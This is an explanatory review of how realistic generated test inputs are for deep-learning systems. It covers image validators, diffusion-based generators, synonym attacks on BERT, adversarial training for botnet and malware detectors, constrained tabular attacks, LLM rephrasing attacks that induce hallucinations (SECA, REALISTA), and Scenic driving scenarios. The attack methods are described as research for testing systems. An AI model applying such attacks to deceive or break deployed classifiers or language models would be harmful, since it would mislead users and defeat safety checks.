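| DeepXplore, house numbers | 52 | 79% | 41 | 20–31 | 0–1 |
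| DeepJanus, house numbers | 46 | 9% | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Across all five generators, DAIV discarded at least 117 of roughly 362 true errors on handwritten digits, or about a third. SelfOracle discarded at least 54, or 15%.

The cause was the background. Every digit in the training images is on solid black, but DeepXplore and DLFuzz can change any pixel, so the backgrounds in their images are often not quite black. People ignore this and read the digit, while the autoencoder, trained only on solid black backgrounds, reconstructs these images poorly.

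Patches of random pixels are rare in practice, so these particular tests may not represent much risk. But a validator that rejects digits with unusual backgrounds will probably also reject digits written on grey paper or next to a coffee stain, and a machine that reads cheques has to process many of those.

DAIV was right to reject digits on unfamiliar backgrounds by the definition Dola and colleagues use. They count inputs as valid if they come from the distribution that the training data represent, because that is where a network should be expected to work. But the classifier's users have not agreed to supply only such inputs. The ordinary test set also already measures performance on images like the training data, so a filter that keeps generated tests close to that data removes much of the reason for generating them.

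Dola and colleagues also sketch a design in which the filter could not hide a failure that reaches users. The deployed system would run the same check on every input and return an error for any that failed it, so users would never get a wrong answer on an input that the filter would have excluded from testing. However, a digit reader built this way would reject most of the DeepXplore digits that people can read.

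### Failures that were not failures

Both validators rejected all 46 of DeepJanus's house-number images that people had accepted, but only about four of the 46 still showed the expected digit. The classifier was right about most of the others, and the test recorded errors only because the expected label was still 5. The validators also rejected nearly all of the 30 images that people had found invalid. Rejecting the whole batch therefore discarded about four true errors and spared engineers about 70 false ones. This was luck, because the validators rejected the images for not looking like photographs and could not detect that the digit had changed.

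Both validators accepted all 74 of Sinvad's house-number images on which the assessors agreed. The assessors accepted 67 of them as valid, but only 9% of those had kept their label, so only about six of the 74 reported failures were true errors. Across all five generators, 38% of the valid house numbers kept their label. On handwritten digits, the two generators that work inside a generative model kept the label in only 58% and 54% of valid images, compared with at least 92% for the other three.

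Searching for failures makes this problem worse. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 images, of which 10 no longer match their labels, and the classifier errs on 2% of the rest, or about 20. If the classifier reads the 10 changed images correctly, the tester will still count them as failures because the answers differ from the expected labels. About a third of the 30 or so recorded failures are then false, even though 99% of the images match their labels. This share grows as the classifier gets more accurate.

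### The opposite error on ImageNet

On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image from every generator, so their 100% scores on the two generators whose images people also accepted in full are uninformative. People accepted only 60% of the Sinvad images on which they agreed with each other, and described the others as showing no real object. Riccio and Tonella explain that ImageNet is so varied that the autoencoder learns to rebuild almost any small patch of texture or edge. It can then rebuild an image made of familiar patches even if the whole makes no sense. DAIV's anomaly set consisted of celebrity faces, which the autoencoder could also rebuild well, so no threshold separated them cleanly from the ImageNet images.

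The 60% figure for Sinvad represents only six images, because the two assessors agreed on just 10 of the 20. Each task also covered a single class, and a 5 may be easier to turn into another digit than a 1. The generators and classifiers date from 2022 or earlier. These limits make the exact percentages a poor guide to other systems, but they don't explain why a validator rejected 65 of 75 readable digits.

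### Diffusion generators

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) is the closest follow-up, and Riccio also worked on it. The team used one search program to drive three kinds of generative model: variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks and the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. They recruited 364 human assessors instead of using automated validators because, they argued, validators check only for resemblance to the training data and ignore the label.

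Each model supplied 100 starting images per task, and the search altered the ones the classifier got right until the classifier got them wrong. When the search took larger steps on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the diffusion model produced 37 valid failures that kept their label, compared with five for the adversarial network and four for the autoencoder. On handwritten digits, the diffusion model produced the fewest, with 12 compared with 42 for the adversarial network and 36 for the autoencoder. On house numbers, none of the three produced more than 15.

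Better images still did not always keep their label. With larger steps, both assessors accepted 82 of the diffusion model's 87 misclassified "teddy bear" images as valid, but only 46 of those 82 still showed a teddy bear. For pizza, 63 of 73 kept their label. The rate of false failures therefore differed greatly between two classes from the same dataset, generated in the same way, which is a good reason not to rely on a study of one class.

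*DILLEMA* (2025) reports a much better result for a generator that combines diffusion with language models. Assessors checked 300 altered ImageNet images and found one that no longer matched its label. But that sample came from all the generated images, not only the ones the classifier got wrong, so the share of false failures could be higher. In driving scenes, pedestrians were still present in 11 of the 13 images with a clear verdict. The other two could produce false failures, because a car shouldn't be faulted for not braking when the pedestrian is no longer there.

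Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, asked people about realism and label preservation separately, unlike the face-recognition survey for SemanticAdv. Their generator, HyNeA, attaches an adjustable network to a fixed diffusion model. For each test, it tunes that network until the classifier gives a chosen wrong answer, while a penalty keeps the picture close to the original.

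| Generator | Kept the label | Realism (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| HyNeA (diffusion) | 79% | 0.75 |
| GIFTbench (earlier diffusion method) | 46% | 0.44 |
| Mimicry (adversarial network) | 29% | 0.39 |

Only 20 people gave usable answers, their agreement was modest, and GIFTbench could generate just two of the ten classes. Still, HyNeA's lead over Mimicry is too large to be explained by chance. A person would still need to remove about a fifth of HyNeA's apparent failures.

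### Better filters

A tester can also tighten the generator itself instead of filtering its output. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured what this costs. They used an adversarial network and moved each latent point w towards the average point w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

Setting ψ to 1 changes nothing, and smaller values give more typical images. On handwritten digits, reducing ψ from 1 to 0.6 raised the share of images that people judged valid from 44% to 80%, and valid failures per 100 starting points doubled from 2.2 to 4.4. But the valid images also became more alike, with the average visual difference between them falling from 0.194 to 0.152.

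Tightening the constraint only when a starting point needed it worked better. This adaptive method found 9.3 valid failures per 100 starting points, and its images were more varied (0.252) than those made with no constraint. But on CIFAR-10 it gave almost no benefit. Each of these validity rates comes from only 25 images, so the ranking of the settings is uncertain.

Studies of the filters give little support for relying on a single score. *TestifAI* (2026) uses a measure of image realism as a stand-in for validity, but includes examples in which a recognisable image and an unrecognisable one have equal scores. Weissl and colleagues found that FID scores fell, meaning they improved, as human ratings of realism rose. The rank correlation was 0.82 after they inverted the ratings so that lower was better on both scales. But they compared different settings of a single generator, which is easier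 than comparing different attacks, a task for which Fazlija and colleagues found automated measures unreliable.

Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, tested the autoencoder approach with a company that uses AI to find faults in power equipment. The company had photographs from South Korea and wanted to know how its system would cope with Canadian weather, so it used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow. Trained labellers and company experts found 54.2% of 6,493 edited images valid. The autoencoder's rebuilding error had almost no correlation (0.02) with their verdicts. Ghobari and colleagues had reused an autoencoder design from earlier studies, and they think that tuning it to these photographs might have helped.

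Their alternative combines 13 measures of how the edited image differs from the original and refers uncertain cases to a person. It reached 96% accuracy when people labelled 19.5% of the power-grid images, and 99% when they labelled 43%. It saved less work on a public set of much smaller photographs, where people had to label 49% of the images to reach 96% accuracy and 82% to reach 99%.

Even a perfect validity filter can exclude tests of a real danger. Ghobari and colleagues count a white-out as invalid because no expert could find a fault in the picture. That is correct under the usual definition, but white-outs do happen in Canada, and a system that reports "no fault" during one has failed, since it should have reported that it could not see. If every test must have a label that a person can assign with confidence, no test can check whether the system declines to answer when it should.

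The most recent study, *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026), replaces the autoencoder with an object detector, which at least checks for the right object. It starts from a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly" and uses a language model to add details. A filter removes captions with improbable wording, a diffusion model draws the rest, and the detector discards any picture in which it doesn't detect a dragonfly. The program keeps the picture that is hardest for a classifier and repeats the process up to three times. One final caption places the dragonfly on a porcelain teacup, surrounded by tiny orbiting planets. The picture is valid and keeps its label, but the scene could not occur in a real photograph.

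To check the detector, seven people judged 699 images that it had not yet filtered. It agreed with them on 521, or 75%, about the same rate as the validators in 2022. It accepted 79 images that did not contain the object and rejected 99 that did. Sivakumar and colleagues consider this good enough to replace human checks, but the 99 wrongly rejected images are unlikely to be a random sample of the valid ones. In their own example, the detector rejected a picture because the dragonfly was hard to see against a turtle. Other vision models are likely to misclassify objects that the detector misses, so filtering with it may remove the failures that the test was meant to find.

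## Whether unrealistic attacks can stand in for realistic ones in text, network traffic and malware

Filtering text can discard real failures, just as filtering images can. Text attacks also can't rely on changes too small to notice, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, because replacing a word always visibly changes the sentence. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes four constraints on text attacks, illustrated with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" *Semantics* requires the meaning to stay the same, which rules out "a winter's day". *Grammaticality* rules out "Shall I compares thee". *Overlap* limits how many characters can change, which excludes heavily garbled spellings. *Non-suspicion* requires that a reader would not suspect an alteration, as many would on reading "Am I gonna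 compare thee".

The constraints that apply depend on the purpose of the test. Someone who shares a pirated document doesn't need to hide the alterations from its readers, who know about them and don't mind. Preserving a text's meaning doesn't always preserve its label. If a classifier sorts passages into modern and Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

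### Human judgements of synonym attacks

Morris and colleagues examined TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two attacks designed to preserve meaning and grammar. Both replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier makes a mistake. TextFooler starts with the words that influence the classifier most, while GeneticAttack repeatedly varies and recombines a pool of altered texts.

Judges rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and Morris and colleagues required an average of at least 4. TextFooler scored 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. Earlier studies had often asked only how similar the two texts were, which makes these attacks look better than they are because people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words. A grammar checker found that 38% of the alterations introduced errors, including some that people almost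 never make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". When judges saw real and altered film reviews in a shuffled list, they classified 69.2% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's constraints to match these judgements. TextFooler represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and allows a substitution if the cosine similarity between the two words' embeddings is at least 0.5. Cosine similarity is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. After asking people about pairs of words, the researchers raised this threshold to 0.9. They also generated texts at five thresholds for the similarity of whole passages, and chose 0.98 because judges agreed on average that texts at that level kept their meaning. They rejected any substitution that introduced a grammatical error. They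 attacked BERT, a 2018 language model, which they had trained separately for each task.

| Task | Success with original constraints | Success with tightened constraints |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (the same task on more varied text) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

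Attack success fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. The threshold for single words had the largest effect. On short film reviews, removing it raised success from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the threshold for whole passages raised success to 28.7%, and removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%.

### What the lost attacks were

One explanation for the fall is that the lost attacks were never real failures. In one review, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and BERT's prediction switched from negative to positive with 99.8% confidence. The new wording is arguably more favourable, so the new prediction may have been correct, but a tester who kept the old label would count it as an error.

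The other explanation is that the strict thresholds also removed genuine failures. In a different review, TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", and BERT's prediction again switched from negative to positive. The two phrases mean nearly the same thing, so this looks like a real mistake, yet the tightened attack found no adversarial example for that review. Both examples come from ten reviews that Morris and colleagues picked at random. TextFooler succeeded on nine of the ten, and the tightened version on only one.

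Both explanations are probably partly right, but the published averages can't show how much each contributes. TextFooler's alterations to short film reviews averaged 3.37 for meaning, which is possible if none of them reached 4 or if as many as 79% did. The word threshold is also likely to discard some good substitutions, because judges rated word pairs out of context. For example, "passable" and "presentable" are nearly interchangeable when describing a film, though not when describing a road.

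A weak search could also have lowered the success rate, by missing failures that the tighter constraints still allowed. Morris and colleagues tested this by running GeneticAttack's search under the same constraints. It raised success on short film reviews only from 10.6% to 12.0%, although it queried BERT about 160 times as often. A better search for synonyms would therefore have raised the success rate very little. GeneticAttack's search did slightly better than TextFooler's under equal constraints, so TextFooler's higher published success rate had come from its looser constraints and not, as it had earlier seemed, from a better search method.

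### Training on attacks that could not happen

Tight constraints also leave less material for training. From 9,595 short film reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples, while the version with tighter constraints produced only 825. But a tester who wants to strengthen a model rather than count its failures might not need realistic examples. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* by training classifiers on unrealistic attacks that take little compute and measuring their accuracy under realistic ones.

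An attack on a malware detector can change either the program's file or the numbers that represent it. The detector usually works from these numbers, called features, which software computes from the file. One example is how many outside functions the program uses. A problem-space attack changes the file and lets the software compute new features, so it always produces an actual file, although the file may no longer run. A feature-space attack changes the numbers directly and can produce a list that no file would give. There is generally no way to check this by running the conversion backwards.

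A constrained feature-space attack tries to avoid such lists. Its objective is to

minimise D(x₀, x̂) subject to H(x̂) = t and x̂ ∈ X_Ω.

Here x₀ is the original list of features, x̂ is the altered list, and D is the distance between them. H is the classifier, and t is the wrong answer the attacker wants. Ω is a set of domain rules, and X_Ω contains every list that obeys them. An unconstrained attack omits the last condition.

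Dyrmishi and colleagues give an example of such a rule from the detection of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers under one operator's control. The detector's features include the total number of bytes, the number of connections, and the bytes per connection. The total must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. If a computer makes 10 connections of 100 bytes each, the total is 1,000. An attack that raises only the total, to 1,200, produces feature values that no real traffic could have. To satisfy the rule, it must also raise the number of connections to 12, for example, or the bytes per connection to 120. Even an attack that satisfies every written rule may be infeasible, because the list of rules may be incomplete.

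The table gives the classifiers' accuracy under a realistic attack, depending on which attack they trained on.

| System under test | No adversarial training | Unrealistic attack | Realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| News topics | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| Neris botnet | 0% | 100% | 100% |
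| Rbot botnet | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

For text, the realistic attack was TextFooler and the unrealistic one was DeepWordBug, which misspells influential words, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". Training on DeepWordBug helped, but in every case much less than training on TextFooler. Extending the DeepWordBug training from 5 passes through the data to 20, with new misspellings each time, did not close the gap. TextFooler training also helped against another synonym attack, PWWS, raising accuracy on film reviews from 12.22% to 27.51%, compared with 19.57% after DeepWordBug training.

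For botnets, the unrealistic attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly shifts the features in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. None of its examples obeyed the domain's constraints, while all the examples from FENCE, the realistic attack, did. Yet training on PGD gave complete protection against FENCE and did less damage to ordinary performance. A detector that called all traffic malicious would also score 100% on this test, because FENCE altered only botnet traffic. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that PGD training had little effect on how well the detector ranked botnet traffic above normal traffic, but this does not measure how many false alarms it would raise in use.

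For malware, by contrast, training on unrealistic attacks gave little or no protection against the realistic one. That attack, AIMED, alters Windows programs and runs them on an isolated machine to check that they still work. Training on PGD raised accuracy under AIMED by just over half a percentage point. Dyrmishi and colleagues also tried MoEvA2, a feature-space attack given rules about the format of Windows programs. All its examples obeyed those rules, but training on them lowered accuracy slightly, to 75.75%. Increasing the number of unrealistic training examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference.

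Examples that obey the written rules are not reliably better for training. Training on examples that broke the rules gave full protection for botnets, but training on examples that obeyed every rule gave none for malware.

### Direction and distance

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain these differences by how each attack moves an input. They compare the directions of the unrealistic and the realistic change to the same input using cosine similarity. They also measure how far each attack moves the input, which they call aggressiveness:

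aggressiveness = D(x, x̂) / D(x, xⁿⁿ),

where x is the original, x̂ is the altered version, and xⁿⁿ is the nearest genuine example that the classifier correctly places in the class the attacker is aiming for. If x is a malicious program, a value of 0.5 means that the attack moved it half as far as the nearest harmless one.

In the malware case, the changes made by PGD and AIMED had an average cosine similarity of 0.39, and their aggressiveness was 0.02 for PGD and 42.26 for AIMED. Training on PGD therefore exposed the detector to small changes in directions that AIMED rarely took. A few extreme files may account for the 42.26, since the paper lists a standard deviation of 629, apparently in the wrong row of its table. The attacks also differed in which features they changed. PGD slightly altered almost all of the 24,222 features, while AIMED concentrated on certain groups, and 266 features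 changed in every AIMED example.

In the botnet case, the similarity was between 0.88 and 0.97. Both attacks also made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, which web servers use for encrypted traffic. PGD found the detector's weak point even though its examples described impossible traffic.

This account separates malware from the other two cases, but it doesn't explain why training on unrealistic examples worked so much better for botnets than for text. In the text experiments, DeepWordBug and TextFooler moved inputs in similar directions (0.89 and 0.92) and by similar distances, yet training on DeepWordBug's examples gave only partial protection. For two of the three botnets, FENCE moved its examples about four times as far as PGD did, yet training on PGD's examples gave full protection. Dyrmishi and colleagues add that DeepWordBug's examples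 cluster in a smaller region than TextFooler's, leaving much of the classifier's boundary untested. This explanation is plausible, but they found it after seeing the results, and three domains are too few to test an explanation with several parts.

It also has limited use as a forecast, because a tester needs some realistic examples to find out whether an unrealistic attack moves inputs in the same direction as a realistic one. A small set might be enough, though, and would take far less work to generate than a whole training set.

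### The price of a realistic example

Dyrmishi and colleagues measured the average time that each attack needed to generate one example:

| Domain | Unrealistic attack | Realistic attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug, 0.15 s | PWWS, 0.57 s | 3.8 |
| Text | DeepWordBug, 0.15 s | TextFooler, 0.7 s | 4.7 |
| Botnets | PGD, 0.12 s | FENCE, 0.95 s | 7.9 |
| Malware | PGD, 0.002 s | AIMED, 45.3 s | 22,650 |

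At these rates, 1,500 malware examples take about three seconds with PGD and 19 hours with AIMED. MoEvA2's examples satisfied the rules but did not strengthen the detector, and each took 36 seconds to generate, nearly as long as with AIMED. Realistic attacks also need more engineering. A domain expert has to write the rules, and anyone who modifies live malware must isolate the machine to avoid infecting their own systems. For text, however, it is hard to justify using DeepWordBug to save time. TextFooler takes less than five times as long per example, and generating four times as many misspellings with DeepWordBug did not make it as effective.

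### A disagreement about TextFooler

Dyrmishi and colleagues take their standard of realism for text from Morris and colleagues. They classify TextFooler as realistic, reasoning that synonym attacks respect all four of the standard's constraints. But Morris and colleagues list the constraints as goals of synonym attacks, and they found that TextFooler often broke them, with human ratings below the required level. Dyrmishi and colleagues ran TextFooler with its default settings, without tighter thresholds.

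Dyrmishi and colleagues checked realism by passing the altered texts through a proofreading tool, which filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful attacks but only 7.3% of TextFooler's. A proofreading tool will catch "pKorly" but not a correctly spelled word with the wrong meaning. Even in the example they give, changing "poorly executed comedy" to "faintly executed comedy" does not clearly preserve the meaning.

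The text experiment therefore compares a misspelling attack with a loosely constrained synonym attack. It shows that training on misspellings protects poorly against synonym swaps, but not how well it protects against swaps that people would accept. Some of the training examples may also have been harmful. If the training data label "just memorable" as "negative", the classifier learns the wrong answer.

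The two studies also reached different results on whether training on TextFooler's examples improves robustness. Morris and colleagues found no significant change after adding the examples to the same collection of film reviews, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues saw accuracy under attack triple. The training methods may explain the difference. Morris and colleagues generated the examples once and mixed them with the original reviews, while Dyrmishi and colleagues generated new ones for each of four training passes and trained on those alone. Both studies are several years old and used small classifiers, so their percentages do not describe current systems.

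### Constraints learned from data

The experiments with botnets and malware belong to a wider field of attacks on tabular data, such as bank and hospital records. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies of such attacks in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*. A feasible change must leave alone features the attacker cannot alter, such as a date of birth. It must also give each feature a permitted value and respect relations between features, such as total debt being the sum of a mortgage and a card balance. Automated checks or domain experts can often spot a record that breaks these requirements. Dyrmishi and colleagues also warn that a small change in the numbers can alter the correct answer. Changing a loan applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" affects a single field, but the bank may then be right to refuse the loan.

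Some attacks treat the rules as a penalty. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), which applies constrained attacks to large pretrained models for tables, uses one called CAPGD that maximises

L(x) − Σ penalty(x, ω),

where L is the classifier's error and the sum runs over all the rules ω. For the botnet rule, the penalty could be |a − b × c|, which would be 200 in the example above and zero for traffic that obeys the rule. The search can still accept a small violation if the gain in error is large enough.

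Writing the rules by hand is slow, so Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, had a program extract them from the data. Their system first alters a record to mislead the classifier. A logic solver then adjusts as few features as it can to make the record obey the rules. To judge a set of rules, they measured how many genuine records it accepts and how many deliberately corrupted ones it catches. These are the results for a bank's customer records:

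| Number of rules | Genuine records accepted | Corrupted records caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

The strictest set caught every corrupted record but would also have excluded about six in seven genuine customers. Ben-Tov and colleagues chose the middle set, which still rejects more than one genuine customer in ten, so the results will miss any failure that affects only those customers. Even a rule written by a person can have this effect. One of their reference rules states that every student is single and no older than 35. About one customer in 500 breaks it, and tests that follow it would not reveal that a model mishandles married students.

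A weak search can make a realism constraint look more protective than it is. Sheatsley and colleagues reported that attacks on a phishing detector succeeded at most 60% of the time under constraints extracted by a different method, and concluded that such constraints make models more robust. CaFA later succeeded 87.6% of the time under the same kind of constraints. Here a better search recovered much of the lost success, unlike in the synonym attacks on BERT. But constraints of this kind caught only 7.9% of the corrupted bank records, so obeying them is weak evidence that an input could exist.

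To check feasibility directly, Ben-Tov and colleagues collected 11 real phishing pages and tried to edit each one by hand to match the features that CaFA proposed. Up to about 55% of the edited pages evaded the detector. The automatically extracted rules did not help, since changing as few features as possible worked at least as well. The rules had missed subtle relations between features, such as the fact that a page whose links are all empty cannot have 20% of them leading to other sites. CaFA ran about as fast as ordinary PGD, so obeying extracted rules no longer needs much computing time. Turning a list of features into a working web page still took manual effort.

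### Rephrasings written by language models

With language models, researchers can search among whole rephrasings instead of single synonyms. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of search to look for wordings that cause a language model to hallucinate, meaning that it gives a false answer or misrepresents the question. For example, a model might correctly solve "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" but fail on "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?"

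SECA starts from a multiple-choice question and a chosen wrong answer. One language model proposes rephrasings, and a second checks whether each has the same meaning and the same correct answer as the original. Of those that pass, SECA keeps the ones that make the wrong answer most probable and rephrases them again. The formal objective also limits perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, to exclude gibberish.

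Liang and colleagues used 347 questions for which each target model had given the correct answer the highest probability. They counted a success if at least one of 30 attempts produced a wrong choice with a hallucinated explanation. Success rose from 10% with the original wording to 37% with SECA on Qwen-2.5-7B, and from 48% to 80% on Llama-3-3B, where more than half of the successes therefore needed no rewording. An attack that inserts nonsense characters did worse than the original questions on both models, at under 1% and 6%. Unlike with synonym swaps, realism did not reduce success here. However, the comparison includes only one unrealistic attack, which started at a disadvantage because its nonsense suffix made the chosen wrong answer less likely.

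Liang and colleagues report that SECA never broke the constraint on meaning, but they measured this with the same model that had filtered the rephrasings. When two people checked a sample, one rejected 23% of the rephrasings the model had accepted and the other rejected 32%. The model had accepted every rephrasing that either person considered equivalent. It therefore let false failures through without discarding any real ones, which is the opposite of the error that image validators made on handwritten digits. These error rates are rough, because the percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 50 prompts. Neither the model nor the perplexity limit tests whether a user would plausibly write the question that way, and SECA's versions were generally longer and more varied in vocabulary than the originals.

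*REALISTA* (2026) moves this search into latent space. For each question, it collects editing directions that each correspond to a valid rephrasing, then adjusts how much of each to apply. This lets it reach wordings that no single rephrasing contains. But as with SemanticAdv, which mixed feature maps of faces, a mixture of valid edits may not be valid itself. The method matched or outperformed earlier realistic attacks on open-weight models. It also caused hallucinations in large reasoning models that could answer freely instead of choosing from a list, a setting in which earlier realistic attacks had failed. A tester who relied on those earlier attacks would have overestimated how reliable these models were.

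## Scenic and driving scenarios written as probabilistic programs

A tester who builds a traffic scene in a simulator has to make it realistic, because there is no original to take realism from, as there is with an edited photograph or a rephrased question. Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019) point out in *Scenic* that if a program placed a dozen cars uniformly at random, some would face sideways or backwards and others would overlap. Their language, also called Scenic, lets the tester state what a sensible scene looks like and leave the remaining details to chance.

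### A short program

This program describes two cars on a road:

```
ego = Car
other = Car offset by (Range(-8, 8), Range(15, 30)),
    facing Range(-5, 5) deg relative to roadDirection
require (distance to other) > 20
require[0.5] other can see ego
```

It uses the syntax of the extended language that Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) describe in a paper also titled *Scenic*. A separate library, written once for each simulator, supplies the map and defines what a car is.

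The first line creates the ego vehicle without specifying a position or direction, so Scenic uses the library's defaults, which place a car at a uniformly random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic there. The second statement places another car 15 to 30 metres ahead and up to 8 metres to either side, then turns it up to five degrees away from the direction of the road. Every value within a range is equally likely.

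The next line is a hard requirement, which every scene must satisfy. The last is a soft requirement with a probability of 0.5. Scenic enforces it for a random half of the scenes and ignores it for the others, so the second car will face the ego vehicle in at least half of them. If 30% of scenes would have met the condition anyway, 50% + 0.5 × 30% = 65% will meet it in total. By default, Scenic also requires every object to lie entirely within the permitted area, be visible from the ego vehicle, and not overlap any other object.

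To generate a scene, Scenic draws a value for every random quantity and checks the requirements. If the scene violates any of them, Scenic discards it and starts again, which is called rejection sampling. For every reasonable scenario that Fremont and colleagues tried, this took at most several hundred attempts and a few seconds. If no scene can meet the requirements, the program never finishes.

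Scenic saves time by pruning, which means ruling out impossible positions before sampling. If a car extends at least 0.9 metres from its centre in every direction, its centre can't be within 0.9 metres of the road's edge. If a car must reach a junction within 10 seconds and can't exceed 15 metres per second, it has to start within 150 metres of the junction. Pruning could cut the number of sampling attempts by a factor of three or more. It doesn't change the distribution, because the requirements would have excluded those positions anyway.

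Testers can also give each vehicle a behaviour, such as following its lane and braking when anything comes within five metres. Behaviours have their own conditions, which can hide failures. For example, the lane-following behaviour can require the car to be on the road. If a car swerves onto the shoulder to avoid a crash and then resumes lane following, it violates this condition, and by default Scenic discards the whole simulation. Testers can add code that steers the car back onto the road, but if they forget, they will lose the runs in which something unusual happened.

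Scenic is one of several scenario description languages. OpenSCENARIO, an industry standard, is an XML-based file format for describing how traffic moves in a simulator. It works at a lower level than Scenic, and the two can complement each other. The Measurable Scenario Description Language, from the company Foretellix, is closer to Scenic but makes probability distributions optional.

### Realism as the author's choice

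The person writing a Scenic program chooses its probability distributions. In the library that Fremont and colleagues wrote for the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, car colours follow published statistics on real cars, while car positions are uniform over the road. The colours therefore roughly reflect what is common in real traffic, but the positions do not, because a quiet street gets as many cars per square metre as a busy one. Testers can fit a distribution to data, such as the gaps between cars in recorded traffic, and a learned prior takes this much further. But Scenic doesn't require data, so a program's realism often depends only on what its writer finds plausible.

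The five-degree limit in the program above rules out some real scenes, although it looks sensible because nearly all cars point along the road. It gives zero probability to a truck that faces backwards and slightly askew, like the towed pickup that two robotaxis hit in Phoenix in 2023, so the program will never generate one, however many scenes a tester draws.

Suppose the tester now lets 1% of cars take any heading, with all 360 degrees equally likely. The truck is inside the support, but a given 20-degree window of headings has a probability of

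0.01 × 20/360 = 1/1,800.

The tester would need about 5,400 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Of every 18 oddly turned cars, 17 would point outside the window, and many would be implausible, such as a car travelling sideways along a motorway. Matching the heading alone would not reproduce the Phoenix truck, which was moving along the road behind another vehicle.

Adding noise doesn't solve the problem. Scenic has a command that adds normally distributed noise to an existing object's position and heading, with a default standard deviation of five degrees for the heading. With that default, a truck turned by 150 degrees is possible, but it is 30 standard deviations from the mean and has a probability below 1 in 10¹⁹⁰, so a tester will effectively never see one.

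The efficient solution is to write a separate program for the unusual case. Fremont and colleagues do this for a badly parked car, where one extra line chooses an angle 10 to 20 degrees from the kerb and another applies it. Every sample then contains a badly parked car, however rare that is on real roads. A tester could describe a towed truck in a similar way, but would have to think of that case first.

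### Finding and repairing faults in a car detector

When the tester has a difficulty in mind, a program can produce many examples of it. Fremont and colleagues tested SqueezeDet, a neural network that draws boxes around cars in images, on scenes from *Grand Theft Auto V*. They first trained it on 4,000 images from general Scenic programs. Its precision, the share of its boxes that correctly matched a car, was 85.7% at noon in sunshine and 72.8% at midnight in rain.

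They then looked at cars that partly hide one another. They started with 5,000 images from an existing collection, whose creators took screenshots while the game's own drivers roamed. They made a second training set by replacing 250 of these images with scenes from a short Scenic program that places one car partly behind another.

| Training images | Precision, ordinary scenes | Precision, overlapping cars | Recall, overlapping cars |
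|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots only | 72.9% | 62.8% | 65.7% |
| 5% replaced with overlapping cars | 73.1% | 68.9% | 67.3% |

These are averages over eight training runs. Precision on overlapping cars varied by several points between runs, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The change in recall is too small to mean much. Deliberately making a hard case more common than in the original data did not visibly reduce performance on ordinary scenes.

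Scenic also helped explain a single failure, in which the detector had mistaken one car, seen from behind at a slight angle, for three. Fremont and colleagues wrote variants of that scene, each changing some features and keeping the others fixed, and generated 150 images from each variant. Changing only the background left precision at 50.5%, so the background was not the main cause. Changing the car's model and colour raised precision to 80.3%. Further variants showed that the car's closeness to the camera and the viewing angle also mattered.

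They then replaced 400 of the original 4,000 training images with scenes of cars close to the camera. Precision on the general test set rose from 82.9% to 87.4%, while recall fell by about one point. When they instead used cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the original image, precision fell to 78.7%, probably because the detector overfit to that one image.

"Close to the camera" is a much more useful diagnosis than "blond hair" was for SemanticAdv, because the experiment varied that feature on its own and retraining on images with it helped. But the test images came from the same game as the training images, so these results do not show how much the detector would improve on real photographs.

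### Steering the samples towards failures

Random sampling wastes effort if most scenes are easy. VerifAI, a toolkit that works with Scenic, uses the results of earlier simulations to choose later ones. The tester states a safety rule in a formal language, and VerifAI then scores each simulation by how far it stayed within the rule or broke it. If the rule is that two cars must stay more than 5 metres apart, a run in which they get as close as 3.5 metres scores −1.5, and one in which they stay 9 metres apart scores 4.

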